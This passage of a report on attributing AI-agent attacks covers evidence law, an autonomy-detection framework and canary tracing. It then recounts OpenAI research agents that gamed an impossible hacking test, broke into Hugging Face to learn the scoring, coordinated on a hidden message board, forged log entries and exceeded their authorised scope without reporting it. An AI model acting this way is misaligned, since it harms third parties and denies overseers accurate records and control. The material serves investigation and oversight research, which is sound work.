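LR is the ratio the method reports for each test item. A method that always reports 1, which gives the court no information, has a cost of 1. One that reports 100 for every AI text and 0.01 for every human text has a cost of about 0.01. If it wrongly reports 100 for 2% of the human texts, the cost rises to about 0.08, because the formula penalises confident mistakes heavily.

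The large detector tests by Nakajima and Mizuno and by Desai and colleagues partly meet this standard for detecting AI use, but they covered abstracts, essays and news rather than intrusions. Nobody has collected the material needed to test methods for inferring human direction. The test set would have to be large and include operations in which someone recorded how closely people directed the agent. A method that makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests could still plausibly have an error rate of up to about 3/*n*, so showing that it wrongly labels fewer than 1% of directed operations as autonomous would take about 300 directed operations with no errors.

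### How American courts test AI evidence

Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls an expert witness must show that the testimony will probably help the court, rests on sufficient facts, and reliably applies a reliable method. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested asking whether anyone has tested the method, what its error rate is, and whether other specialists have reviewed and accepted it. An analyst who relies on Pangram in court should expect these questions.

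The rule does not clearly apply when no expert testifies. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system without knowing how it works. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, writes in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026) that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Similarly, an employee of the freight company could paste the suspicious script into a chatbot and repeat its answer in court.

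Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The version the committee published for comment in August 2025 applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Some commenters saw no need for the rule yet, while others, including the ACLU, replied that such evidence was already appearing in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

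In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now and redrafted it. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Some commenters had suggested unbiased validation tests as that other proof, which would suit a detector with well-measured error rates but unexplained results.

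Rule 707 is still a draft. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

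Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, to statements by AI. Furman's committee thought the rule a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Either change would affect a detector's assessment of the freight company's script much more than the script itself, which is an object in evidence, not an opinion.

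### Instructions, direction or control by a state

A different test applies under international law when investigators suspect a government. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Under Article 8, a state is responsible for the conduct of a person or group acting "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" that state in carrying out the conduct, and any one of the three is enough.

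The International Court of Justice has interpreted control narrowly. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but did not attribute their abuses to the United States because there was no proof that it had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. In Bosnia's case against Serbia in 2007, the court confirmed this test and rejected a looser one based on overall control of a group. It also required "fully conclusive" evidence for accusations as grave as genocide.

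Proof that an AI chose the steps does not settle the matter, because Article 8 concerns the relationship between a state and people. An agent is neither a person nor a group of persons, so a lawyer would probably treat it as a tool and ask who its operator was working for:

| Hypothetical case | Is the state responsible? |
|---|---|
| A ministry hires a contractor to break into a named company, and the contractor's agent chooses every step | Probably, because the instructions covered the break-in |
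| A patriotic hacker types every command without any contact with the government | Not under Article 8 |
| A ministry asks a contractor to collect public documents, and the contractor's agent breaks into a network to get them | Uncertain; the commission's commentary asks whether such conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it |
| Intelligence officers run the agent themselves | Yes, under Article 4, which covers a state's own organs |

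The state is probably responsible in the case where the agent is most autonomous, but not in a case where a person controls every step, so contracts, payments and messages between a government and an operator are much more useful evidence of state responsibility than confabulations or posting times. Even Anthropic's records of the 2025 espionage campaign mainly covered what the operators told Claude, not what anyone had told the operators.

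### A framework for judging behaviour

Bollinger and colleagues propose a way to tell autonomous AI activity from human-directed misuse by its behaviour. They adapt a probability expression that Voudouris and colleagues developed for evaluating AI systems:

p(*v* | π, θ)

Here *v* is the behaviour of interest, π is the context that an observer can see or change, and θ stands for hidden properties of the system, such as its actual goals. The expression gives the probability that a system with those properties shows the behaviour in that context. In a laboratory, a researcher keeps the system fixed, changes the context and observes how often the behaviour occurs. Bollinger and colleagues apply the same idea to security monitoring. Backing up data during office hours is normal, but sending the same backup to an outside server at three in the morning should trigger an alert.

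They divide the behaviour into three "pillars" and rate how feasible each is to detect:

| Pillar | What it would measure | Expected sign of autonomy | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal patterns | The timing and rhythm of actions | Continuous or extremely fast activity, without pauses for a person to read results and send a new command | Low |
| Decision-making signatures | The route taken around obstacles | Efficient but strange choices, with repeated self-correction | Medium |
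| Output patterns | The amount and structure of the output compared with the assigned task | Far more work than the task needs, such as rewriting a database's whole history instead of changing a few figures | High |

The expression runs in the opposite direction from an investigation. It starts with a known kind of system and predicts behaviour, whereas an investigator sees the behaviour and wants to know what kind of system produced it. To use it, the investigator would need a likelihood ratio:

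p(*v* | π, autonomous) / p(*v* | π, directed)

and nobody has measured either probability. The security expert whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed about thoroughness compared an autonomous AI with a human attacker who does the minimum. A person can also ask a model to disguise a whole code base in one sentence, so thoroughness may distinguish AI from human labour much better than autonomy from direction. VoidLink was extremely thorough, and one person apparently directed it.

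The output pillar is also hard for outsiders to apply, because it depends on knowing the assigned task. Copying every file on the freight company's server is excessive if someone asked the agent for one invoice, but not if they asked for everything, and the victim sees only the copying.

The interviewed experts saw almost no difference between human-directed and autonomous AI in single decisions, such as how an agent reacts to a firewall. One expected a difference across a whole attack, since an autonomous system might do everything itself rather than buy stolen passwords or tools from other criminals. But a person with a capable agent might not need to buy them either.

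Bollinger and colleagues had no labelled cases to test the pillars on, so they had no error rates. When they published the framework on 23 June 2026, they knew of no well-documented rogue attack by a fully autonomous AI. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That attack fits the output pillar well, since hundreds of agents broke into a company mainly to find out how a test was scored. But a single match found after the event doesn't show how often human-directed attacks would also fit the pillar. The red-teaming exercises that Bollinger and colleagues suggest would provide better evidence if they included human-directed agents for comparison.

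### Tracing an agent to an account

*Who Owns This Agent?* takes up a narrower problem, which is how to find the account behind an agent that uses a company's hosted model. The victim can see the agent's actions but not the account, and the company can see the account but doesn't know which of its many sessions caused the harm. The proposal connects the two with "canaries", distinctive signals planted in material that the agent will read:

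1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, secretly picks some canaries and puts them in a message, web page or file.
2. It notes when the agent reads the material.
3. It asks model companies to search their logs for those canaries around that time.
4. A company that finds matches produces a ranked list of sessions and accounts to investigate.

The simplest canary is an unusual string, such as an invented reference number. In the study's tests, exact searches found every such string that reached the model. An operator can defeat this by having software reword everything before the model sees it. The study therefore also tests semantic canaries, which are features of meaning or structure, such as a caller's mood combined with a topic. A session matches if the company finds enough of the chosen features in it.

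With five semantic canaries in each session, of which the company had to find three or four, the results were:

| | Web pages | Conversations | Hacking exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked sessions found | 96.9% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Found after general rewording | 96.2% | 83.1% | 92.9% |
| Found after rewriting aimed at all possible canaries | 93.9% | 19.2% | 71.4% |
| Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | 10.6% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

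At a large company with 10,000 unrelated conversations active at the time, an error rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 false matches. A stricter rule that requires the company to find six of nine canaries would reduce this to about 20, but would find only 79% of marked conversations. The matches could therefore serve as leads but would not prove a case against any one customer.

An operator can also refuse any input that seems to contain canaries. In the strict conversation test, this rejected 84% of ordinary conversations, which would ruin most scams. But the conversations in these tests were synthetic, and the hacking exercises used only 150 unmarked sessions to measure false matches.

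The method works only while an agent is still reading new material, so the freight company would have needed canaries on its server before the intrusion. It also fails if the operator runs an open-weight model privately. If the operator uses stolen access, as Symantec's attacker tried to do, the records lead to another victim. If the operator switches between model providers, as MJ Rathbun's did, each has only part of the record.

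Tracing an agent to its owner, even perfectly, would not show how much the owner directed it. In the espionage campaign, a trace would have led to people who had picked the targets. In the Hugging Face case, it would have led to OpenAI, which had not ordered the attack. The trace would look the same in both cases, and only the agent's prompts, outputs and reasoning could show the difference.

### What OpenAI's records showed

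Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in its own tests. According to *Who Owns This Agent?*, attribution came only when the two investigations were connected. OpenAI then let outsiders examine its records, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

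They spent six days at OpenAI and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a hidden message board the agents had set up. They could not question the main model, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents.

The records showed what people had told the agents to do, which the RubyGems and wiki researchers couldn't determine. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. They were told that they could attack a given program only through one specified weakness and that any other approach would fail. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 of them found the message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging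 Face. People had therefore set the goal but ruled out the steps that the agents chose.

The reasoning also revealed a motive that would have been very hard to infer from outside. An investigator who saw agents taking private data from an AI company might have suspected commercial spying or the theft of test answers. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined at the busiest time. The classifications overlap:

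| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about, or access to, the program that scored the test | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| An assignment or agreed division of work among the agents | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

The agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but they sought details of the scoring because they assumed it would check their transcripts for cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had no such check, so the attack was largely based on a false assumption. Unlike an invented account number, this assumption left no evidence for Hugging Face to find.

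Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, and another reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access, and the agent that proposed the plan dropped it. Only three to six considered reporting the activity to anyone outside the group, and none did. What the agents wrote and did is much better evidence about intent than the word "malicious" in a RubyGems comment, though a model's written reasoning may not show what really caused its behaviour.

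The agents also gave one another orders. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. An outsider who intercepted such an order could easily have mistaken it for a human commander's, but the records showed that another agent had sent it. However, an OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, so people may have influenced this behaviour without writing any instruction for it. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the training.

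### The limits of six days on site

Even provider records can mislead people who see only a selection of them. After the two-day visit that OpenAI originally planned, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These turned out to contain only about 30% of the agents' relevant activity. On the third visit they received a broader set, which raised the share to a little over 90%. Until then, they had thought that "PHASEONE" on the message board meant a stage of a project. It was an agent's name, and usually referred to the coordinator.

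At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, also contained false entries, where an agent had made the log show a command or result different from the real one. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the test's scoring, not human investigators. Subtler changes would have been harder to notice. The transcripts also had no timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the timing.

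The three investigators couldn't have read all the material themselves in six days, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that its analysis often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was describing, and they couldn't rule out that its reports were deliberately false. Nobody measured the error rate of this analysis, which a court applying Rule 702 would want to know. The direct quotations and the instructions are stronger evidence than the counts of motives.

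OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning, although the private version had more than a hundred, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR disclosed that it had known it risked discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. The investigators stood by their conclusions and wrote that, except where the report noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions.

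The agents' transcripts provide the least evidence about whether people were checking. OpenAI began a security investigation on 5 July, after heavy agent activity caused an outage in an internal system, and approved new experiments two days later. The attack followed within a week. Internal messages and monitoring records from those days would be needed to judge how well staff supervised the agents, but the agreed questions covered neither OpenAI's safeguards nor its own investigation.
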